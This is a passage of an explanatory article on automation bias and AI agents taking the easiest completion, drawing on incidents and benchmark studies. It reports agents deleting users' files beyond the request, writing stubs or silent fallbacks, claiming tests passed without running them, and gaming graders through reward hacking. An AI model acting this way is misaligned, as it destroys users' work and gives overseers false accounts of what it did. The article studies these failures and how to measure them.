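# Automation bias and the tendency of AI assistants to take the path of least resistance

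## What are the two tendencies, and why study them together?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early research on it was about pilots and industrial plant operators. The bias now matters to anyone who gives work to an AI assistant, because assistants tend to take the path of least resistance. When an instruction leaves something open, they often fill the gap with whatever finishes the task most easily. If the user then approves the result without looking at it, the assistant's guess goes uncorrected.

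A case from early November 2026 shows most elements of the problem. William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find a year of lecture notes gone, along with the syllabus he was using that term. He later recovered everything through Dropbox and told the story publicly as a warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude had already admitted the deletion in a message, which the Polish magazine PC Format relayed in *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026). Claude listed the deleted files and said it had found one wrong citation while checking the pages but had not edited the notes. It had gone far beyond Baude's request without completing it.

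It is unclear why Claude deleted the files. Claude apologized to Baude, writing "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," but that explains very little. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or through what interface. Cross leaves three explanations open: a misread instruction, a bug in the tools that handle files, or permissions wider than Baude intended. A bug would be an ordinary software fault, and we would learn nothing from it about how assistants fill gaps. The case is useful for naming the parts of the situation but is poor evidence about causes.

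Claude was working as an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools in repeated steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent that goes wrong can change what is on the disk, whereas a chatbot can only put a wrong sentence on the screen. The model itself still only produces text. Other software, called the harness, runs the model's commands, returns the results and controls when the user is asked for input. In a job like Baude's, the model might write a command to list the folder. The harness runs it and sends back the list, then the model writes a command to open the first file, and so on until it writes a closing message instead of another command. At some point in Baude's session, a loop like this removed his files.

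Many harnesses can interrupt the loop with an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse an agent's proposed action before it runs. Harnesses differ in which actions trigger a prompt, and users can often loosen the settings. Because the interface has not been disclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether Baude ever saw such a prompt. But the files disappeared while he was at lunch, so the harness presumably did not wait for his approval then, whether because of its settings or because of some permission he had given earlier.

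The Chinese portal 新浪网 reported in *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) that when people online asked Baude what he had told Claude to do, he said he had simply asked it to update the page numbers in old class notes. This is an underspecified instruction, meaning one that leaves open what to do, what to do it to, or how far to go. It is unclear what "update" meant here. Headlines said Claude was "renumbering pages", but the wrong citation in Claude's message suggests that the numbers referred to pages in a book. The request also leaves open which files count as old notes, and whether the new version should overwrite the old one or sit beside it. Baude was not careless to omit these details, because people leave most of what they want unsaid, and a human research assistant would have known without being told to spare the current syllabus.

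### Drift, and its two forms

Drift is an assistant's tendency to finish a task in the easiest way the instruction leaves open, without any aim of working against the user. The assistant moves toward whatever counts as "finished", such as a program that runs without an error or a folder that looks tidy. Definite instructions tend to keep it on the route the user had in mind, but where they leave a gap, it can take an easier route the user didn't intend. "Easiest" means roughly the fewest steps and obstacles. It doesn't imply that the model feels effort or wants to avoid it.

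An assistant can drift by doing too little while making the task look finished. A programmer asks for a function that checks passwords and gets a stub, a placeholder with the right name that accepts any password. Or the assistant reports at the end that the program passed its tests, though the assistant never ran them.

A less obvious version is the silent fallback, which Goedecke describes in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, drawing on his work with several coding agents. His example is a system that groups wiki pages by topic. A sensible way to build it is with the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network of links. An agent will usually write the Louvain code, then add a simpler method in case that fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. If the Louvain code breaks, the program still outputs groups of pages, and its owner may never learn that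 they aren't based on topic. Goedecke has seen agents do the same in programs that fetch data from an outside service, where they may quietly fill in part of the data with placeholders, and in spam filters, where they fall back from a clever method to a keyword search.

A fallback can be good engineering if it is disclosed, as when a shop's website shows yesterday's prices, with a notice, while its database is down. Silent fallbacks cause harm, and Goedecke thinks they do the most harm when people use agents to try out new ideas. Someone preparing a change to a finished product can find the fallbacks and remove them before submitting it. Someone testing an idea typically runs the code and measures the result without reading it line by line, so they may be measuring the fallback instead of the idea. Goedecke does not think anyone designed this behaviour deliberately. He also passes on a report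 from a users' forum that an instruction to write no fallback code supposedly works if it is repeated several times, which suggests that giving it once is not always enough.

Drift can also take the form of doing too much. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear some outdated drafts out of a folder. The careful way is to open each file and delete it only if it is an outdated draft. A broad command that empties the folder removes the drafts in one step, but it also deletes everything else. An agent overreaches when, in pursuing the user's own task, it takes an action the user did not authorise. Some writers call this overeager behaviour. Two other cases resemble Baude's. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife's PC* describes a request to tidy a computer that ended with the loss of family photographs. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes an agent that was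 clearing out a test copy and followed folder shortcuts into the developer's real files.

Doing too little and doing too much have a good deal in common, although users experience them very differently because one leaves work unfinished and the other destroys files. In both cases, the agent has very often skipped a check. The agent that empties the folder hasn't found out what was in it, and the agent that follows a shortcut into the real files hasn't established where the shortcut leads. Whether a skipped check results in a stub or a deletion depends on what the agent was doing at the time. Asking an agent to be more thorough, or less ambitious, therefore addresses only half of the problem.

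### Over-reliance, and its vocabulary

The other tendency is automation bias, in which a person gives a machine's output more weight than the evidence against it. For example, a diner adds up a restaurant bill on a phone, mistypes one of the prices, and pays the total on the screen even though it is plainly too much for two bowls of soup.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability justifies. A cook who has stopped checking the oven even though the timer sometimes sticks is complacent, but a cook who checks just as rarely and has a timer that never sticks is not. Showing that someone is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the system fails, as well as how often the person checks it. Automation bias concerns how a person weighs the system's output rather than whether they check it. In practice the two overlap, since someone who trusts the output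 too much has little reason to check.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a writer types "form" instead of "from", the spell-checker doesn't flag it because "form" is also an English word, and the letter goes out with the mistake. In a commission error, a person follows an automated system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

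Finally, approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval prompts as they accumulate. Cookie banners on websites are an everyday example. Someone new to them may read the first few and consider the choices, but some weeks later they click "Accept" without reading the text. Approval fatigue differs from plain carelessness in that the person paid attention at first.

All of this applies to agents with little adjustment. If a user accepts the wiki program because the agent didn't report the alphabetical fallback, that is an omission error. Allowing a deletion even though the prompt shows the wrong folder's name is a commission error, and approval fatigue probably contributed if this was the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. The forms of drift correspond roughly to the kinds of error, with doing too little leading to omissions and doing too much leading to commissions. But doing too much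 can also lead to an omission error, as when an overreaching command never triggers an approval prompt and the user fails to notice the damage afterwards.

### Why the two belong together

Drift and over-reliance are worth studying together because the usual safeguard against an agent's wrong guess is human review, which over-reliance weakens. One could also reasonably study them separately. Drift occurs in language models, and the people who train the models and build the harnesses can do the most about it. Psychologists were documenting over-reliance in people long before coding agents existed.

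Relying on human review makes sense because, when an instruction is underspecified, the missing information is generally in the user's head. An automatic check can establish that a command is valid and that a program runs, but it can determine whether Baude wanted his syllabus kept only if he or someone else has written that down. So the natural arrangement is for the agent to propose an action and for the person to compare it with what they meant.

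The comparison takes attention, though, and attention is hard to sustain with a fast agent. The agent can produce proposals faster than a person can read them. If most are harmless, the reviewer learns that approving is usually right, and each new prompt looks more like an interruption. People also delegate to free up time, and carefully reviewing every step uses up much of the time saved, so the people who gain most from an agent also have the strongest reason to skim.

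A vague instruction leaves the agent room to guess, and it also leaves the reviewer without a written standard for checking the guess. Someone who asked for a folder to be "organised" and sees a proposal to delete duplicates has to decide on the spot whether that is what they meant. It is easiest to approve the proposal, and they may then feel that they had meant it all along.

Studying the agent and the reviewer separately doesn't give the risk of the two together. The chance that a reviewed action does harm is the chance that the agent proposes a harmful one, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer lets it through. The second chance may well depend on the first, because a reviewer who rarely sees a bad proposal has less reason to look for one. If it didn't, engineers could work on the first and leave the second to psychologists. Some of the benefit of a better agent could therefore be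 lost to weaker review, though how much is an empirical question and the loss may be small.

Baude's notes were recovered because Dropbox had kept earlier versions, not because of review. Cross stresses that those versions were outside Claude's reach. The backup limited the blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a wrong action spreads and how hard it is to undo, without anyone having to pay attention at the right moment. A developer named Grigorev had a similar accident, in which Claude deleted the live version of his system and its database. According to Tom's Hardware, he admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" to run the commands that manage his servers. He has since added deletion locks and stopped the agent from running those commands, and he intends to review every plan it presents and carry out any destructive step himself. Unlike the locks, which work even when he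 isn't concentrating, the reviews will protect him only as long as he keeps reading the plans.

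## Why does a capable assistant take the easiest completion?

Developers first train an AI assistant to predict text (pretraining), then steer it toward the replies that raters prefer, then reward it for completing tasks that software can check. When they release it, they limit how much computation each job may use. Each of these steps can push the model toward the easy completion, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Experiments support this for preference training and automatic grading, at least in small models. Pretraining's role is mostly inferred, and the effect of limits on computation is less simple than one might expect.

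### Pretraining and the typical case

In pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Training raises the probability of the token that came next, so the model learns to continue a passage the way similar passages usually continue. This works well when the passage determines what should follow. If the passage leaves that open, the model still produces something, most likely the typical continuation. For example, if most scripts in the training text clear a folder by emptying it, emptying it is the most likely continuation of a request to clear a folder.

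In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Some of the study's questions lacked a number needed for the answer. People who answer an incomplete question may fill the gap from their own circumstances. When asked who the prime minister is, for example, they may name their own country's. The models were more likely to estimate the missing figure, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus and calculating with it. This finding comes from a limited reading of the models' working, and the study did not vary pretraining, so it illustrates the explanation but does not test it.

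There is also some theory behind it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Their proof concerns false statements of fact, whereas drift concerns gaps in an instruction. In both cases the model produces something specific that its input doesn't determine, but extending the result to drift is an inference.

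### Raters and the clarifying question

In preference training, raters compare two replies to the same conversation, and developers adjust the model toward the kind of reply that wins. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) gave an early account of how this could discourage clarifying questions. A rater normally judges a reply without seeing what happens next. This is fair to a direct answer, which is already complete, but the value of a clarifying question depends on the answer it eventually leads to, which the rater doesn't see. Zhang and colleagues speculated that raters therefore favour "complete but presumptuous answers". In their example, a user asks about football, and GPT-4 and Gemini each assume one meaning of the word in their answers.

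They then based the preference on what happened after the model's opening move. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, the model replied again, and the preference went to whichever opening move had led more users to the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needless questions. Three models trained this way scored 4 to 5 F1 points higher than the same models trained on single replies. F1 rewards a model for giving the answers that users wanted and penalises it for giving others. So looking one turn ahead does make questions worth more in training. But the preferences came from simulated users and answer keys, so the claim about human raters remained speculation.

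*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined preference training more directly. The researchers saved ten versions of an open model, Mistral 7B, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and ten more during preference training. Each version played the supporter in real emotional-support conversations, and the researchers checked whether it asked questions and acknowledged what it had heard at the same points as the human supporter. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on how closely the model matched the human. The match worsened as preference training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-up questions.

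A possible reason is that only 13.77% of the preferred replies in the preference data contained a question, against 18.35% of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, but Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on real human feedback. In the Mistral runs, the consistent decline was in how well the timing of the model's questions matched that of humans. Follow-up questions became rarer after preference training, but clarifying questions did not, making up less than 1% of replies both before and after. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can make a model worse at judging when to ask. It is weaker evidence that the training stopped the model from asking clarifying questions, since it rarely asked them beforehand. Later work has largely accepted the diagnosis and focused on remedies, such as the reward for useful clarifying questions in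 *SpeakRL* (2025).

### When does asking pay?

Simple arithmetic can show when asking the user is better than guessing. Suppose an assistant's best guess about what the user wants is right with probability p. A right result is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −L. Asking reduces the value of the result by c, to account for the delay and annoyance, and we assume for now that the user's answer always leads to the right result.

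Guessing is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and asking is worth 1 − c. Asking is better when

1 − c > p − (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

c < (1 − p)(1 + L).

The first factor is the chance that the guess is wrong. The second is the loss if it is wrong, which is the value of the right result plus any damage the wrong one does.

If p = 0.6 and L = 0, a wrong result is worthless but harmless, and asking is better whenever c is below 0.4, meaning that the burden of the question is less than 40% of the value of the finished task. If a wrong result instead destroys something worth four times the task, then L = 4 and the threshold rises to 0.4 × 5 = 2. Asking is then better even when its burden is up to twice the value of the task. That would ordinarily be too much for updated page numbers, but it is small compared with losing a year of lecture notes.

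The assumption that an answered question leads to the right result is optimistic. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), one version of the LLaMA model chose the right kind of action on about 96% of ambiguous questions but reached the right final answer on only about 12%. If q is the chance of a right result after asking, the condition becomes c < (q − p)(1 + L), so a question that doesn't improve the assistant's chances is never worth asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives an example from a task where a model must work out what a speaker is referring to and each question reduces its reward. A method that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one that never asked, and its average reward was lower (0.486 compared with 0.584).

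An agent can often find out for itself instead of asking. It can open a file before deleting it, or check where a shortcut leads. If checking would resolve the uncertainty, the same threshold applies, with c now standing for the effort of checking. An agent that skips an easy check makes the same mistake as one that doesn't ask when it should.

### Rewards with nobody to ask

In much reinforcement learning, nobody is available to answer the assistant's questions. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader such as a set of software tests rewards each attempt at the end, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. With p = 0.6 and L = 0, an attempt that ends in a question earns 0, because it leaves no finished work to grade, while a guess earns 0.6 on average, so the model learns to guess. It would learn the same at p = 0.01, because guessing would still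 earn more on average than asking.

The lack of a penalty for damage matters as much as the lack of a user. If a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses L, and stopping earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being right beats stopping only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 4, that threshold is 0.8. A guess that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average, so a model would do better to stop, even with nobody there to reply. But a grader that only runs the tests effectively sets L to zero, so an agent that empties a folder on the way to a working program gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

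The tests developers use to compare models have the same defect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that under right-or-wrong grading the best strategy is never to abstain, and lists well-known benchmarks that grade this way, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) surveys influential evaluations and finds only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

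Two studies offer evidence on whether models learn what the arithmetic predicts. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measures abstention, which means declining to answer directly, whether by saying "I don't know", hedging or asking for clarification. In its comparison of one model's training stages, reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced abstention where it was called for. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models tuned only to follow instructions, and found a wider gap between answering well and abstaining well in the reasoning versions. They attribute this to the reasoning training. Comparing finished models can't rule out other differences between them, but the two results agree.

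In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the reward used in training. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, the cylinder is equally likely to be under either of the other two. An agent that guesses at this point is right half the time, and the reward for a correct answer is the same whether it guessed or lifted another cup first. The researchers trained three vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, with this kind of reward. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point with one standard training method and by 5.1 with another.

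They then trained the models on a different reward, which scored each step by whether the evidence so far justified it. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average. In new games of the kinds used in training, the share of answers given too early fell from 64–97% to 35–43%. The new method also selected its training examples differently, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The models were already answering too early before any of this training, so the experiment shows that rewarding outcomes fails to correct the habit but doesn't show where it came from.

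A model can also stop asking questions even when someone answers them. In the reference task of *When to Ask, When to Answer*, questions got replies, and some cases needed two or three questions. But in one reinforcement learning run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes and ended with less reward than it could have had. Other runs of the same method didn't do this, so the training can cause this failure but doesn't usually.

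For commercial agents, the explanation is still an inference. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that rewarding completion selects for a bias toward action, but they tested finished agents and did not train any. Their agents were about as ready to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system as when it would be contained. This would be expected if training had never penalized damage, though other explanations would also fit. Goedecke's similar "best guess" is that models learn to write silent fallbacks because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed during training.

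### When the easy route runs through the grader

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's grader without doing the task as intended, follows from the same incentive. A grader only ever checks part of the task, so if passing the check is easier than doing the task, training favours passing the check. For example, a function that accepts every password will pass a test that only tries the correct one. Researchers have also documented cruder cases, in which coding agents delete the tests or make the program exit before the tests can fail.

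In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied the mechanism with logic puzzles about trains. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model must state a rule that explains the directions. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it carries a red car. But a model can also write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". This restates the directions without giving a rule, but a grader that checks only the directions will accept it.

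To tell the two apart, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and graded the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. Some lists were harder to spot than this one. GPT-5 phrased one as a general rule, writing in effect that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through the individual cars.

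Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, including the GPT-5 family, took this shortcut repeatedly, while models without that training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never did. The shortcut also became more common as the puzzles got harder, with 40 cases across all models in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. This fits the idea of a path of least resistance, because finding a rule gets harder as the puzzles do, while listing the trains stays easy.

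Comparing finished models doesn't establish the cause, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model identically except for the grader. With the grader that checked only directions, a gap opened partway through training between the model's score on that grader and its score after renaming, and it kept growing. With the grader that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. This is unusually clear evidence that models learn the shortcut when trained with a weak grader, but it comes from a single family of puzzles, and the fix depended on knowing which shortcut to block.

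### Limits on tokens, time and effort

Running a model costs money for every token it reads or writes, and users dislike waiting. Developers and customers therefore limit how much work an agent does. The evidence is mixed on whether an agent cuts corners when it is short of tokens.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested budgets in a randomised experiment in which small open models repaired faulty Python programs. In the main comparison, the model fixed 73.5% of the programs with practically no limit and 53.5% under a cap that allowed roughly two attempts. The cap also cut the tokens used per repaired program to about a twelfth.

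Some of the capped agents received a sentence stating their budget, and others received an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo. The agents that knew their budget fixed 57.9% of the programs, and those with the placebo fixed 60.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. If agents took short routes to stay within a limit, knowing the limit should have changed their results. The loss seems to have come mainly from the harness cutting agents off, since nearly half of the capped runs with no added sentence ended because the tokens ran out. A cap can leave work unfinished, but this experiment gives no evidence that it makes an agent choose an easier route.

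Giving agents more time doesn't necessarily stop them from taking the easier route, either. The agents in *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) wrote software tests containing mocks, which are stand-ins that imitate a real component. With a larger time allowance, many more of their tests ran without error, but the mocks did not become correspondingly more faithful to the real components. This is much as one would expect of agents that treat a running program as a finished one.

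An effort setting, unlike a cap, changes how the model behaves from the start. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how long it thinks. At lower effort, Claude also makes fewer tool calls and tends to go straight to action, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. FutureSearch, which tests AI models on research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort effectively ignored the company's standing instructions about how to do the research. A low effort setting can therefore cause the skipped checks behind much drift, though here the user has, in a sense, asked for them.

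Two changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how an attempt to save time or words can lower quality in ways that routine tests miss. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort because long thinking sometimes made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and the company reversed the change about a month later. In April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests after the release included one on which the instruction lowered scores by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it within days. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both episodes, though neither measured drift directly.

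Pressure to be brief can also make a model more likely to ask. Anthropic's guide says that at lower effort Claude tends to ask for context instead of using tokens to work something out. In the human study of *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained to ask better questions used 2,698 tokens per round, compared with 5,563 for the untrained one. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar effect in training. When their reward favoured recognising unanswerable questions, adding a simple length penalty still left the models better at abstaining than they had been at the start, although it also made their answers to ordinary questions less accurate. A model under pressure to be brief is pushed toward the shortest acceptable ending, which may be a question or an "I can't tell" if those count as acceptable.

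### Will more capable models outgrow drift?

One might object that all this is temporary, because a sufficiently capable model would understand that Baude wanted to keep his syllabus and wouldn't need to ask.

A very capable assistant should indeed ask less often, because better understanding raises p, the chance that its guess is right. At p = 0.95 with no damage at stake, asking is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is less than 0.05 of the task's value. But even a very capable assistant can't infer a preference that nothing in the instruction or the files reveals. Potential damage, L, also raises the threshold. If a wrong result does damage equal to 20 times the task's value, the threshold at p = 0.95 is 0.05 × 21 = 1.05, so asking is still worth more than the whole task. People tend to give more capable agents access to more important things, which would raise L while p improves.

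Models can often recognise the gap when asked about it, although the objection assumes that they guess because they fail to notice it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who was the president?", which depends on the year. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of them. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates partly reflect a general tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked.

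Reasoning models give better evidence because their working shows the gap without anyone asking about it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes a question about the price of a long payphone call that leaves out the initial rate. In its working, the model routinely identifies the missing rate within a few sentences, then answers anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed no more than about a quarter of their working to identify what was missing from an unanswerable question. The models then carried on, often at greater length than for answerable questions.

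Capability alone doesn't seem to close this gap. *AbstentionBench* finds that abstention does not improve with model size. In the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The best support for the objection comes from *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), in which smaller models were especially prone to ask too few questions as conversations grew longer. Even there, good performance seemed to depend less on raw reasoning than on how well developers had aligned the model and how well it inferred what people meant.

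The experiment with the cups separates understanding from behaviour most directly. Sin and colleagues had their agents write down, before each move, which answers were still possible. When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained agent had listed several possible answers, it still committed to one 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and the task. After training with the new reward, that fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The trained agents' lists were not consistently more accurate, and with the same amount of evidence their answers were no more likely to be right. They did better because they kept gathering evidence while their lists still had more than one answer.

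## How often do agents guess or overstep, and when?

Like the cup-lifting agents, agents that maintain software systems often commit to one answer while several are still open. Ji and colleagues measured how often this happens, using UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine jobs such as deleting old files, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each job is worded 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how exactly they identify its target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or live system (two levels). The files, tools and correct result are the same for all 32 wordings, so any consistent difference in the agents' behavior should come from the wording.

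One of the jobs is to delete a stale branch, a separate line of work in a code repository that nobody needs any more. A clear request might be "Delete the branch login-test-2 in the demo repository", and a vague one "Delete the old one" (these examples are not the benchmark's own prompts). Suppose the repository holds three branches that look old, and a colleague is still working on one of them. The clear request leaves the agent nothing to decide, but after the vague one it could list the branches and ask which one the user means, delete the oldest, or delete all three.

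A checking program then compares the repository before and after the run. The run is a safe success if only the intended branch was deleted. Deleting the colleague's branch counts as a wrong target, and deleting more than the job required counts as exceeding its scope, though a single command can do both.

Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of a model with a harness and switched off approval prompts so the agents could act without approval. The table covers the runs in which an agent acted, pooled over the five pairings.

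| Change in the wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Scope exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named exactly → vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Action: explicit → vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage: contained → shared or live | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vagueness about the target did by far the most harm, cutting safe success from 67.9% to 8.6%. Part of this drop follows from the experiment's design, because when a request fits several objects, even a sensible guess will often be wrong. The more telling result is that the agents kept guessing, acting in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when the request named it exactly. Vagueness about the action did less harm, since an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it.

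Agents went ahead about as often when the possible damage was contained (65.5% of runs) as when it wasn't (64.0%). But the kind of job made a large difference. In jobs that changed a single object, such as a ticket or a build file, agents exceeded the scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs, depending on the area. They did so in 59.8% of runs for jobs on deployment and web traffic and 77.2% for jobs on infrastructure, though the last figure is based on few jobs. Both of these kinds of job go through shared settings, where an edit meant for one service can change others, so agents overstepped most where a mistake would spread furthest.

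The paper's headline figure is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the pairing. Over all runs, including those in which the agent didn't act, the range is 27.0–46.3%. Neither range shows how often agents overstep on ordinary requests, since only two of each job's 32 wordings fully state both the action and the target. The checker also accepts only one correct result per job, so it may have marked some defensible alternatives as oversteps.

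### Does an agent that asks more overstep less?

When the agents held back, they either asked the user a question or stopped at something like a plan or a dry run, without finishing the job or asking anything. They almost never refused outright.

How often agents asked depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under one harness and 44.5% under another, whereas DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions, but they did not test this.

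Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions under Codex than under OpenCode but overstepped about as often, in 32.6% of runs compared with 32.2%. It also had fewer safe successes under Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%. Part of this gap is an artifact of the test, which ended a run when the agent asked a question. In ordinary use, the user's answer would sometimes have led to the right result. The extra questions seem to have come in runs that would otherwise have ended in a plan or a success, rather than in the ones that did damage.

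The agents also asked for clarification most readily when the missing information was easy to put into words. They asked steadily more often as the target grew vaguer. As the action grew vaguer, the share of runs in which Haiku under Claude Code asked rose to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, such as which of three branches the user means, while a request that is vague about everything does not.

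### Overstepping on everyday requests

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to a project, and the fifth, named .env.old, is the only copy of the login details for a live system. A user casually asks an agent to clean up the folder. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in the example deleted the login details, and in one run Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

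Telling an agent what it is authorised to do can almost completely stop it from overstepping. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included such a statement. Claude Code running on GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%. Ordinary users seldom spell out these limits, so a benchmark that does so in every prompt will make agents look more careful than they are in practice.

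Telling an agent what it may touch probably helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain and depends heavily on the situation. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In their full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which varied the style of the prompt, the files and other features at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

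The gaps between harnesses were larger. Across the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. These rates are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were not overreach. These errors all occurred in one type of scenario.

That figure is not a good reason to choose OpenHands, which came out worst in a later test by many of the same researchers. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four harnesses with five models, and OpenHands overreached in 36.2% of runs on average and 42.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The test is designed to elicit overreach. It starts from harmless tasks, adds small pressures to the prompt or the files, and gives more runs to the kinds of task that have already caused trouble. It also counts any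 file that the agent adds or deletes unasked, so a harness that left working files behind would do badly. The researchers think that the new counting method and the focus on troublesome tasks both raised the rates, but they do not isolate what moved OpenHands from best to worst.

Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. Qu and colleagues call this an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can bring out the behaviour, and they expect it to be higher than the rate on a representative set of tasks. The harness accounted for 56.1% of the explained variation between pairings of model and harness, the model for 20.8%, and the particular combination of the two for 23.1%. GLM-5 overreached in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. In both benchmarks, the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model, although the best harness differs between them.

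Some cases also show how hard it is to say what a user has authorised. In one SNARE task, the user asks the agent to move an old database to a new layout and reuse the existing configuration. All four agents in the example copied the live system's connection details into the new script, where any reader can see them, although they could have referred to the setting by name. The benchmark also counts opening the settings file as out of scope. But the user had asked the agent to reuse the configuration, so reading the file was arguably part of the job, and only the copying was clearly wrong.

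Agents can overstep even when clear instructions leave less room for argument about what was asked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 7,400 specific tasks, such as completing a named function or moving it to another file. On the file-management tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 deleted files outside the request in 12.0% of cases, and GPT-5 in a harness called smolagents did so in 24.0%. Some of these errors came from a task in which the agent had to find and remove the one file that didn't belong in a folder. Agents often skipped checking which files the rest of the program used, and removed the wrong one.

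In that study, agents failed to read the files they depended on in up to 98.5% of cases, but that figure also counts agents that read more than they needed. It comes from one model in one harness on one kind of task. Claude Code's rate ranged from 18.5% to 73.5% across the three kinds of task. That is high for a check that usually takes one command, but it doesn't show how often the agent read too little.

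### Doing too little

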